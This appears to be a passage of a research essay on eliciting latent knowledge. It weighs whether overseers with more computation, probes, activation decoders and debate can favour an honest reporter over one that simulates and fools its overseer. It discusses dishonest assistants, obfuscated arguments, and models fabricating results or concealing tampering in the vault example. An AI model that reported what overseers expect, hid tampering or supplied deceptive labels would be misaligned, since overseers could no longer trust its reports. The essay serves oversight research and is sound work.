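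The oracles recovered some information that was not in the text. In one test, other researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the model had learned invented facts about fictional people, and the oracle had to recover them from activations on a prompt that gave only the person's name. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, although the models themselves answered open-ended questions correctly more than 80% of the time. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty.

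In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, mostly by improving the training data and reading several layers at once. The oracles still frequently made things up. One remedy was to sample ten answers to each question and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed on it. This raised accuracy on the secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it took ten times the computation and only 19.4% of the questions got an answer. Reading the internal state can therefore also be a best-effort process.

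In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model describes an activation without being asked a question, and a second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions made many false claims about the text the model had been reading, and the rate stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking because, as Anthropic acknowledges,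 nobody knows independently what an activation encodes.

A description can be nearly 500 tokens long, so describing a single activation can take almost 500 times the computation the model spent on the token it came from. Doing this for every token would exceed the limit on the finished system's running time. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the computation by describing the average activation over a stretch of text. Whether this worked depended on where the information was. The secret word showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over longer stretches steadily diluted it. Signs that the model had fabricated a result were spread over the whole fabricated passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the stretch became longer than the passage.

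These decoders can also miss information that a method that needs much less compute can find. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then removed the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. In a second test, a language model had to pick a true account of a conversation from a set of close but false ones. On a scale where 0% is no better than using mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% with the descriptions for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript.

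Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also got a disappointing result in *Would this change your answer?*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it had access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a third tool for reading activations than when it read only the transcript. The autoencoder's output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

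The probe in the hint experiment had an easier task than the decoders, since it was trained on that exact question and only had to output a score. Still, its success means that the decoders' size and failures are poor measures of T(P), which is a minimum. The decoders have the same architecture as the models they read because they start as copies of those models. A smaller decoder might do as well, so their cost is at best an upper limit on T(P).

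### Whether larger models need more complex readers

The fixed-overseer argument depends on how T(P) grows. If one kind of probe keeps working as models grow, the growth is easy to calculate. The following figures use the widths and depths that McKenzie and colleagues list for three Llama models:

| Model | Model's operations per token | Probe on one layer | Probe on all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
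| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 × 10^9 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 × 10^10 | 8,192 | 262,144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4 × 10^11 | 16,384 | 1,310,720 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the model's own computation grows 70-fold, while the one-layer probe's grows fourfold and the all-layer probe's grows 20-fold. The probes' computation grows more slowly because a model's parameter count, P, is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. If layers and width increase in proportion, the one-layer probe's computation grows as P^(1/3) and the all-layer probe's as P^(2/3).

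If the predictor kept growing, simulating a fixed overseer would eventually take less computation than probing the predictor. Suppose simulating the overseer takes 2 × 10^9 operations per token, as much as running the smallest Llama model. The one-layer probe would need that many operations when the predictor had about 10^26 parameters. The all-layer probe would need them at about 4 × 10^15 parameters, which is 60,000 times the size of the largest model in the table. These thresholds would hardly matter in practice, provided that a weighted sum still worked at those sizes.

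Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, provide the best evidence on that condition. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The six tasks included judging whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful and whether content breaks a policy. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps", which made it hard for a probe to succeed by using superficial features of the wording.

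With a million training labels, the error (1 minus the AUROC) fell as a power of model size N, measured in billions of parameters:

error = A × N^(−α)

For an all-layer probe judging truth in the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model cut the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. The same pattern held in all five families, though at different rates. It also held for a simpler probe that read only the last token at one layer. Larger models also needed fewer labels. To get halfway from chance to its final accuracy, the all-layer probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest.

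The simple probe became more accurate and needed fewer examples as models grew, which suggests that bigger models don't store these concepts in increasingly tangled forms. More complex probes helped a little. The all-layer probe, which had almost 30 times as many weights as the simpler one on the 7-billion-parameter model, was more accurate once it had enough labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it overtook the simpler probe at about 9,100 labels.

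This result, however, depends on both how many facts a model knows and how easy each one is to read. A larger model knows more facts, so a probe on it can make fewer errors even if each fact is no easier, or slightly harder, to read. Measuring only how hard the facts are to read would require comparing models of different sizes on facts they all know. Probe accuracy also does not always improve with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could recover a pairing set up earlier in the text. Their accuracy was near chance on models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and similar, between 0.65 and 0.71, on the models with a billion or more.

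There is less evidence about decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Opus 4.6 and two smaller Claude models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder reconstructed activations less well than the other two, which might suggest that a bigger model's state is harder to put into words, but it did best on four of the five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. The researchers gave the three autoencoders different amounts of training and caution against using them to compare models of different sizes.

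### What a cheap probe may be reading

All six of Wu and Wei's tasks concern topics that people often write about. A model trained on human text is likely to represent falsehood or harm in a form that its later layers can use, and a probe can then use it too. But translation is hardest when the model uses a fact without computing it explicitly, and successful probes on familiar concepts provide almost no evidence about how common such facts are.

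An unsuccessful probe is also hard to interpret. The model may not have the information, or may have it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Bazzani and Mossing faced this problem when no change to their method made their descriptions better at revealing the age of a blog's author. They suspect that the activations contain little information about age, partly because even Claude Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring the other two attributes they tested.

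A more serious difficulty for the comparison is that a probe that takes little computation could itself be a human simulator. Suppose a model's activations contain an estimate of whether the diamond is in the vault and an estimate of whether a person watching the footage would think so. A probe can read either estimate with a weighted sum that takes about 16,000 operations. With perfect labels, the two probes would be equally accurate and use the same amount of computation, so a time penalty couldn't separate them. If the labels had predictable errors, the probe that reads the person's opinion would score better.

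A predictor of camera footage would rarely need to estimate what people believe. A language model might well do so, because forecasting what people write often means forecasting what they believe. Models do represent some facts about writers. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on the age of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's writer and the period in which a book was written. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model identified all three more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. These attributes are very different from a writer's beliefs about a particular vault, but information of this sort would reduce the computation needed to simulate an overseer.

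McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than the broader concept. Some mistakes came from simpler cues. One probe gave a high-stakes rating to a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and changed the rating when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

To tell the two kinds of probe apart, researchers need labels that don't come from anyone's opinion. Denamganaï's hint experiment got such labels by running the model again without the hint, and the transcript alone wasn't enough to determine them. A linear probe could still detect the hint's influence, which is better evidence that translation takes little computation than a high score on human labels would be. But the probe recovered a fact about the model's own processing, which the researcher could check by running the model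 twice. That check isn't available for facts about outside events, such as whether the diamond was still there after a burglary.

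## Whether an overseer can be given more computation than the predictor

### A more complex labelling process

In 2021, before the report on eliciting latent knowledge came out, Paul Christiano proposed favouring honest answers by making the labels harder to simulate. Researchers would label training questions in two ways. In the simple process, a person on the scene says what is happening. In the complex process, researchers collect camera footage, answers from many people and records from computers, then use AI help to work out the best answer they can.

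The two processes agree on most questions. Christiano wanted a small dataset on which the simple process was always right. A larger dataset would add perhaps 10% more questions, where the complex process caught a mistake made by the simple one. A reporter that simulates the person on the scene gets these extra questions wrong. A direct translator gets them right, but so does a reporter that simulates the complex process.

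Christiano's argument for the translator used description length rather than running time. In his example, a simulator of the simple process takes 1,000 bits to specify, a simulator of the complex process takes 2,000, and a translator takes 10,000. By length alone, the translator is by far the worst of the three, so he looked for a way to offset its extra length.

Christiano proposed giving the model two parts that each answer questions. Training would then fill in the rest of the model, including what it knows about people, so that the two parts agree on the small dataset. A translator contains a lot of information about what words mean. If one part is a translator and the other reports what people would say, requiring them to agree determines how the people in the model use words, so training doesn't have to specify it again. Christiano estimated that this would save up to 10,000 bits.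 Using two copies of the same simulator would save nothing, because they agree automatically.

| The two answering parts | Bits to specify them | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translator and simulator of the simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Translator and simulator of the complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Two copies of the simulator of the complex process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

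The translator has a 1,000-bit advantage, which equals the difference in length between a simulator of the complex process and a simulator of the simple one. Christiano hoped that AI assistants would create this difference, because a model can't easily contain another model as large as itself. He admitted that he was assuming a lot, and he worried most that an efficient simulator of the simple process might need equally complicated tricks, which would eliminate the advantage.

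It is also doubtful that AI assistants add much description length. If they are copies of the predictor, "run the predictor a thousand more times and combine the answers" is a short instruction, but carrying it out takes a lot of computation. The obstacle Christiano had in mind, that a model can't easily reproduce the work of many models like itself, therefore applies better to the amount of computation than to description length.

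### More computation for the predictor also helps the overseer

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report on an online forum, a reader questioned the argument that simulation becomes less demanding relative to translation as the predictor grows. The overseer has learned as much from AI helpers as the computing budget allows. If the predictor's budget rises, the helpers' budget presumably rises too, and the simulator has to simulate a more sophisticated overseer. The reader asked why the report seemed to allow for something like this when discussing a penalty on computation but not when discussing a penalty on length.

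Christiano agreed that similar reasoning applied to both computation and description length. He emphasised computation partly because it seemed plausible that researchers could keep generating harder computational problems, whereas description length might have a ceiling, set by the best model of the world that people can reach through science. He added that helpers with many parameters of their own would make training much more expensive. He usually imagined them sharing parameters with the predictor, in which case they would add little to its description length.

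Computation has no such restriction. Christiano argued that researchers don't need very many high-quality labels to rule out bad reporters, so they can use a lot of computation on each label and reach "giant ratios" of overseer computation to model computation. He added that length and computation did not differ in kind and that he didn't hold strong views on the matter.

Another reader, Ben Pace, asked how much computation the helpers would have compared with the AI system that runs the vault. Christiano answered that it would depend on how much high-quality data the reporter needed, which was probably a small fraction of what the predictor needed. He often imagined the helpers having 10 to 100 times more computation time.

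Even a ratio of 10 rules out the most literal kind of human simulator. If every helper is as capable as the predictor, a reporter that ran a copy of each helper would need more computation than the whole system has. The helpers can use this much computation because developers need their labels only once, during training, while the finished system has to run in about the same time as the original predictor every time someone uses it.

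But a human simulator can do best-effort inference in the model of the world that the helpers have given the overseer, as Christiano told Pace, so it doesn't have to copy the helpers' work. S(O), the computation needed to simulate the overseer, can then be far lower than O, the computation the overseer used. Researchers can raise O by paying for more computation, but whether S(O) also rises depends on which questions they ask.

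### A labelling budget

Some rules of thumb for language models give an idea of how large O could be. The calculation is only an illustration, since a predictor of camera footage might have quite different costs. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations, and reading t tokens takes about 2Pt. Suppose developers spend a share e of the training computation on N labels, and each label concerns a case that is t tokens long. Each label then gets 6ePD/N operations. Dividing by what the predictor spends on the same case gives

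ratio = (6ePD / N) / (2Pt) = 3eD / (Nt)

P cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend directly on the predictor's size, although D, N and t may all change as systems grow.

Take D as 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used to train Llama 3, and let each case be 1,000 tokens long. Let e be 1%, to keep the extra training computation small. The number of labels then determines the ratio:

| Labels (N) | Overseer's computation per label, relative to the predictor's | Tokens a helper of the predictor's size can process per label |
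| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 45,000 | 45 million |
| 100,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 million |
| 4.5 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 45 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.45 | 450 |

The overseer has 10 times the predictor's computation for each case with 45 million labels and 100 times with 4.5 million, which are the two ends of Christiano's range. With 100,000 labels, "giant" is a fair description. The overseer and the predictor have equal computation for each case at 450 million labels, and with a billion the overseer has less than half as much as the predictor.

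The budget doesn't cover training the helpers. Training a separate model as large as the predictor from scratch would roughly double the total computation, adding about a hundred times the 1% set aside for labels. So the figures make sense only if the helpers are the predictor itself or lightly adapted copies of it, as Christiano imagined.

Human time may run out before computation does. If a person spent ten minutes on each label, 100,000 labels would take about 17,000 hours, or eight people working for a year. A billion labels would take about 83,000 people working for a year. At that scale, the helpers would have to produce nearly all the labels, with people checking only a few.

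### How many labels a reporter needs

Christiano and colleagues don't estimate N. When they discuss labelling errors, they use 10,000 and one billion as examples, and the ratio differs by a factor of 100,000 between the two.

They give reasons to fear that the number is high. Eliciting knowledge is hardest when the honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor, and a complex reporter may take a lot of data to learn. The obvious way to learn it faster is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, but they want to avoid this because a predictor that already contains a model of human behaviour would make the human simulator easier to learn.

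Results from current probes leave the question open. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe got halfway to its final accuracy with fewer than 10,000 labels, but it was used to answer one question at a time about familiar concepts. A reporter that had to find diamonds in an unfamiliar model of physics could need far more labels.

This weakens the claim that researchers need few labels, since the cases in which translation takes the most computation may also be those in which each label gets the least. But the overseer doesn't need more computation than the whole predictor. S(O) should be compared with T(P), the computation needed for translation, which can be a small part of the predictor's total. If translation takes 0.1% of the predictor's computation on a case, an overseer that uses 45% as much computation as the predictor still uses 450 times as much as the translator. If translation takes 6%, as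 in the activation oracle example, the overseer uses 7.5 times as much.

At a billion labels, O falls below T(P) only if translation takes more than 45% of the predictor's computation. A reporter that used that much computation would already strain the limit on the finished system's running time, so that limit excludes most of the cases in which the overseer couldn't use more computation than the translator. The more serious problem with a billion labels is their quality, because a helper that can process only 450 tokens can't read a 1,000-token case, let alone investigate it.

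Developers could instead mix low-compute and high-compute labels. Low-compute labels on easy questions could teach the reporter the overseer's vocabulary, and a smaller number of high-compute labels could test whether it was simulating a careless overseer. In the example above, half the computation would produce 50,000 labels that each use 4,500 times as much computation as the predictor, and the other half would produce a billion labels that each use 0.225 times as much. Only one label in 20,000 would be high-compute, so a simulator that got all of those wrong would lose 0.005% of its accuracy. Developers would therefore have to give those labels much more weight in training.

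Finding suitable questions also takes computation, because Christiano's earlier proposal depends on cases that the simple process gets wrong and the complex process gets right. If the simple process errs on one question in a hundred, finding 10,000 such cases means running the complex process on a million questions, which lowers the ratio from 45,000 to 450. Christiano also suggested using hypothetical cases, which a model could generate to show how the simple process might fail. Enough good cases of this kind would avoid much of the search.

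### Long reasoning and trees of subquestions

The simplest use for 4.5 million tokens is to let one assistant think for a long time. Suppose an assistant is looking for signs of tampering and needs 1,000 tokens to consider each possible attack. It can check 4,500 of them. For the camera with 100 weaknesses, that is enough for every single weakness and most pairs, but less than 3% of the combinations of three. (The true number would be somewhat lower, because the rule of two operations per parameter leaves out the growing cost of looking back over earlier text.)

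The person in charge can't follow reasoning of that length. At 250 words a minute, reading 4.5 million tokens would take more than 200 hours. If the person reads only the conclusion, the label is the assistant's opinion, and researchers need some other reason to believe it.

Christiano and colleagues mention a group of methods that try to supply such an overseer, including debate and iterated amplification. The core idea is to train assistants only on tasks that people can keep breaking down until the smallest subtasks are simple enough for a person to evaluate directly. It may be enough if people can break down the evaluation of a task in this way, rather than the task itself. For example, an assistant might divide "Is the diamond still there?" into whether anyone opened the display case, whether the footage really comes from the camera, and whether any of the actions could have changed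 what the camera records. Other assistants would then divide each of those questions again.

A tree of this kind with three branches at each question and ten levels of division has 3^10 = 59,049 questions at the bottom and 88,573 in total. If each question takes 1,000 tokens, the full tree takes about 89 million tokens, roughly 20 times the budget per label when the developers need 100,000 labels. The budget is enough for the full tree if they need only about 5,000 labels. For 100,000 labels, the tree can have at most seven levels, with 2,187 questions at the bottom and 3,280 in total.

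Simulating the result can take much less computation than the number of questions in the tree suggests. If many branches lead to the same question, a simulator can answer it once and reuse the answer. If only 500 of the 88,573 questions are distinct, the work is closer to 500 answers than to 88,573. If the final verdict is a majority vote over the bottom questions, a random sample of a few hundred will usually predict it unless the vote is close. Sampling can therefore reduce the computation needed for simulation as well as for translation.

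These shortcuts are less effective when the questions in a tree are distinct and the verdict depends on every one of them. Checking the claim that a plan contains no tampering produces such a tree, because one hidden step is enough to make the claim false. But a simulator that can guess where the tampering is can go straight to that branch, so the amount of work also depends on how good its guesses are.

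All this assumes that the assistants are honest. Christiano and colleagues say that there may be no safe way to train such assistants, but they assume for the sake of argument that the assistants do science effectively and describe the results as well as they can, because they want to know whether eliciting latent knowledge would still be hard if everything else went well. In practice, developers would have no such guarantee, and a dishonest assistant could use millions of tokens and still produce wrong labels.

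### What a debate computes

Debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, is a way to get the benefit of a large tree without answering every question in it. Two AI systems defend different answers, and a person decides which has made the better case. In the ten-level tree, one debater would answer the main question and its three subquestions. The other would pick the subanswer it thought was wrong, and the two would then argue about that one. After ten rounds they would reach a single question at the bottom, which the person can judge directly.

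If both debaters play perfectly, the person reaches the same verdict as they would have by going through the whole tree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, in theory, ideal debates of manageable length can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time.

The overseer does not compute for that astronomical amount of time. Suppose each debater writes 1,000 tokens in each of the ten rounds. The debate takes 20,000 tokens, or 20 times what the predictor uses for a 1,000-token case, while the tree it replaces takes more than 88,000 times as much. A reporter that has the debaters' models and information can reproduce the label by rerunning the debate. S(O) is therefore at most about 20 times the predictor's computation, however large the tree is.

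The debaters can do better than this only if they do more computation before they speak. An honest debater has to know which subanswer is wrong in order to challenge it, and finding out may require working through much of the tree. That computation counts towards O. A quick guess takes less computation but makes the label less reliable.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed part of this problem in 2023. They considered questions that a procedure could settle in T steps, some of which require human judgement. In their "doubly-efficient" debate, the honest debater can win with work that grows as T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. For a procedure with a million steps, T log T is about 20 million. The number of judgements the person has to make doesn't grow with T.

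This result suits the cost argument better than the original result. The honest debater carries out all T steps, so O grows with T. Human time no longer limits how large T can be, so the developers can choose a procedure as long as their available computation allows. They still need to know of a procedure that would settle the question, however, and the debater needs enough computation to carry out every step, because the theorem doesn't turn a small amount of computation into a large one.

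It also doesn't cover arguments that nobody can check in full. A dishonest debater might present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the bad step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can produce such an argument with little computation, but its opponent would need an impractical amount to refute it.

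In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial answer. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to point to an error. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues with that claim. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

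One of those assumptions is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences between probabilities. If every step in the 1,000-step argument has to be right and each is independently 99.9% likely to be right, the argument has a 37% chance of being sound. If each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the chance is 90%. Nobody can reliably tell whether a single step is 99.9% or 99.99% likely to be right, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an argument of this form.

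Prover-estimator debate makes labels more trustworthy by reducing the computation that an honest debater needs. This doesn't increase the computation needed to simulate the overseer, and a reporter could adopt the same efficient strategy. Getting both correct labels and a large S(O) requires questions that take a lot of computation to settle even with the best-designed debate.

### Gradient descent and science

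With more computation for each label, an overseer can apply what it knows more thoroughly, but it may still not learn what the predictor knows. The predictor gets its model of the world from gradient descent, which adjusts the predictor's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. People improve their models by reading, arguing, forming hypotheses and doing experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could make this much faster, but people would still have to understand the changes.

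Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. For example, they think it very plausible that training a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would take much less computation than training a system that could break down and explain why a protein folds as it does. In such a field, the best available understanding might be a large neural network, and people might know nothing about it except that it makes good predictions.

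In the vault example, this could mean that training assistants to teach people everything the predictor knows would take far more computation than training the predictor. A solution that needed such assistants would fail the requirement to use only a small amount of extra computation. Within that computation limit, the developers would get the best model of the world that people could reach with assistance, and a human simulator could do its inference in that model. The simulator would answer every training question correctly, as far as anyone could tell, but fail when the vault's AI exploited something outside the overseer's model.

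The label budget, one per cent of the training computation, is enough for 450 billion tokens of assistant reasoning, or about as much text as three million books. The developers could use it for labels or for research. But the predictor learned from 15 trillion tokens using a hundred times as much computation, and there is no formula for how much reasoning it takes to rediscover what the predictor learned in a form that people can follow. Research may also require physical experiments, which computation alone can't replace.

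The objection is a worst-case argument, not evidence about actual systems. Christiano and colleagues say only that it looks plausible. They allow that someone might still refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they don't see how such an argument would go. Each time someone proposing a method asked whether people might discover a particular fact through some experiment, a critic could answer no without contradiction.

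Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that science may sometimes be more efficient than gradient descent. They think a deep change in physics, such as the move from rigid bodies to atoms, is an unusually good candidate for this, especially if scientists tracked how the new structures gave rise to the old ones. They worry more about a predictor whose concepts are messy and fit no level of description that people would recognise.

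One response is to use gradient descent to improve the overseer's model as well. A speculative method called imitative generalization searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve the predictions they make with AI assistance. Ideally, this would give the overseer the best model that the same training budget could find. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the best model might have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict what the camera would show without knowing how to use the model to label whether the diamond was still there.

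But they suggest that understanding a model may be much easier than finding it. They compare this to being given the program that simulates our universe and a way to watch it run. Discovering the program's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch themselves moving around in it might work out in a few years which parts of the program corresponded to familiar things. If so, an overseer could use extra computation to interpret the predictor's model instead of rebuilding its knowledge independently. The developers would still have to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence, which is the original problem.

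The objection weakens the argument from computation less than it weakens proposals that require the overseer to know everything the predictor knows. An overseer who never learns that repeatedly reading one part of a computer's memory can corrupt the parts next to it can still label thousands of other cases correctly. If simulating those labels takes more computation than translating, a time penalty favours the translator, which could then report a theft that relied on corrupted memory even though no overseer could have labelled it. This works only if the training episodes contain no tampering that the predictor understands and the overseer doesn't, because the resulting wrong labels would favour the simulator.

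## Which training questions make simulation costly but leave translation cheap

An overseer can do a lot of work to reach an answer that is easy to predict. Suppose an overseer adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, which takes 999,999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. A reporter trained on such totals doesn't need to repeat the additions, because only the answers affect its loss.

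The quantity to compare with T(P) is therefore the cost of the cheapest function that produces the right labels:

S = the lowest cost of any function that turns the observations into the overseer's label in every training case

The observations are the footage, the actions and the forecast. Using millions of tokens of reasoning per label raises O, the overseer's own computation. Nobody has shown that it also raises S, and this is the central gap in the argument from computation.

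The gap is hard to close because doing so requires ruling out every function that is easy to compute, including those nobody has thought of. The hardness theorems for Bayes nets don't do this because they cover only the worst case. The easiest function to compute doesn't have to resemble the overseer. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could learn to reason for itself in several ways that all give perfect answers in training, and that the human simulator is only one concrete possibility.

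Some fast functions are shortcuts that work only in training. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table that memorises every training answer. In his milder example, a program learns to predict how spheres bounce in a box. If the spheres mostly hit their close neighbours during training, the fastest accurate program checks only neighbours for collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. Hubinger concludes that the translator has to beat every other way of matching the labels, not just the human simulator. More varied training data would remove the sphere shortcut, as he acknowledges, but the designers of a training set would have to anticipate which shortcuts it left open.

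### Two tests for a training question

A training question favours the translator only if its answer takes a lot of computation to work out from the observations and is already in the predictor's internal state. Variations of one example can cover all four combinations of these conditions being met or unmet.

Suppose a note in view of the vault's camera tells a courier which of 1,000 lockers to put the diamond in. Lockers 1 to 500 are to the left of the door and the rest are to the right. The forecast footage shows the courier taking the diamond and turning left. The overseer wrote the note, so they know the answer to any question about it.

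If the note is in plain writing, the simulator can read the locker number, and the predictor has probably read it too, to forecast which way the courier turns. If the question is whether the number's digits add up to an even number, the simulator can still answer easily, but the predictor probably hasn't computed the sum because it doesn't help predict the courier's turn.

Suppose the note is in a cipher with a 30-bit key, which has about a billion possible values. Trying them all at 1,000 operations each takes about 10^12 operations. A predictor with enough compute for this search can predict which way the courier will turn, and its internal state then contains the locker number. The footage only narrows the locker to one of 500, so the simulator has to run its own search for the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many for either the predictor or the simulator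 to try.

| Question | Costly to reach from the observations? | Already in the internal state? | Effect on the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which locker does a plain note name? | No | Yes | Favours simulation once the predictor is large enough |
| Do the locker number's digits add up to an even number? | No | No | Favours simulation, since the translator must do the sum as well |
| Which locker does a note with a 128-bit key name? | Yes | No | Favours neither |
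| Which locker does a note with a 30-bit key name? | Yes | Yes | Favours translation, if reading the internal state is cheap |

The condition in the last row matters because a fact can affect the forecast without appearing in any one place, as when a physics simulation traces light from millions of points.

A predictor also probably wouldn't search a billion keys just to find out whether someone turns left or right. The search would be more useful if the footage went on to show the courier opening locker 417, but then the simulator could read the number off the forecast. A good training question should be about a fact that has a large effect on the footage but isn't visible in it. Camera tampering is a good example, because whether the camera is replaying an old picture determines every frame, yet the frames look the same as genuine ones.

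### When the inference in training is easy

Christiano and colleagues use the questions in the first row of the table to construct a counterexample to the time penalty. Exact inference throughout the overseer's Bayes net is infeasible, but the simulator only has to solve the problems that come up in training. If those are easy, the computation it needs stops growing, and translation takes more computation than simulation once the predictor is large enough.

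Adding some hard questions helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose translation always takes 10^9 operations, while simulation takes 10^6 on an easy question and 10^12 on a hard one. The average cost per question then depends on the share of hard questions:

| Share of hard questions | Always simulate | Always translate | Simulate the easy ones, translate the hard ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
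| 1% | 10^10 | 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^7 |
| 0.1% | 10^9 | 10^9 | 2 × 10^6 |
| 0.01% | 10^8 | 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^6 |

With these figures, simulation and translation take the same amount of compute when one question in a thousand is hard. More troubling, the last column shows that the mixed reporter takes far less compute than either pure method in every row. Christiano and colleagues state the general requirement that the training set must make translation an efficient way to save time, and that no other change to the simulator can save more.

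A mixed reporter that simulates the overseer whenever the footage looks normal is dangerous, because it would miss the thefts that nobody can see. But to treat hard questions differently, it must first detect them. A note in cipher is easy to detect, so it makes a poor training question even when the predictor has broken the code. Tampering that leaves ordinary-looking footage makes a much better one. If the reporter needs a lot of computation to distinguish those episodes from uneventful ones, it saves computation by translating in both.

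Even a mixed reporter would contain a working translator that researchers could try to extract. Christiano and colleagues consider easy inference a much more hopeful counterexample than their others because they can't rule out that a clever dataset could give the translator a large enough advantage, though they don't say how to build one.

One suggestion for making inference harder was to hide random parts of the input, so that the reporter would have to work out what the overseer had seen. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* replies that the simulator could choose the best answer given its uncertainty. Hiding parts of the input can make inference harder, but it does so for any predictor that works from the same incomplete input.

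### Why encrypted text favours neither reporter

Encryption lets the overseer create, with almost no computation, questions whose answers take a lot of computation to simulate. By the definition of S above, matching every label for notes encrypted with 128-bit keys would take an astronomical amount of computation.

However, no reporter would use that much computation. The simulator would guess among the 500 lockers on the left and be right 0.2% of the time. The translator would find no locker number in the internal state, so it would have to guess too. Both would have the same loss on these questions, and neither would gain from any further computation within its limits. Neither reporter can get every answer right on questions like this, so the useful comparison is how many each gets right with a given amount of computation.

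A key helps the translator if it makes the code neither trivial nor unbreakable. Translating the locker number takes 10^9 operations, which is more than it takes to search for a key shorter than about 20 bits. A predictor that can use 10^12 operations on the note can't try every possible key if the key is longer than about 30 bits, so the useful keys are between about 20 and 30 bits long.

S also has a ceiling for questions whose answers the predictor has worked out. A reporter could always repeat the predictor's inference from the observations and then translate the result, which here would take 10^12 + 10^9 operations. So S can't exceed about 1,000, even if the overseer uses 45,000 times as much computation as the predictor.

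### Labels from someone who already knows

People often know things without having to infer them. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to illustrate how a hidden fact can become observable. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Similarly, an overseer who opens the vault the next morning can see what someone with only the footage has to infer.

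An operator who tries to fool the observers and then supplies the labels also has this advantage, because the operator chose the plan. But the operator chose it using concepts that the observers share, so the observers could follow the plan if the operator explained it. A simulator can therefore match the labels by searching the overseer's net more thoroughly than any observer would.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a simulator that does the best inference it can and fails only when the predictor has also missed the tampering, in which case the translator is wrong too. The translator is then no more accurate than the simulator on any training example, so only the amount of computation the search takes can still separate the two reporters.

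This better simulator would still fail in use if the vault's AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knew. An operator who chose the same actions would probably have done so by chance and would be as surprised by the theft as anyone else. A reporter that predicts what the operator would say could therefore report that the diamond was safe.

Simulated worlds are another source of known answers, since their designers can look up what happened. The Alignment Research Center doubts that people could build enough realistic worlds to train a competitive predictor. If the predictor also learned from real footage, the reporter might translate only in the simulated worlds.

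### When the overseer knows more than the predictor

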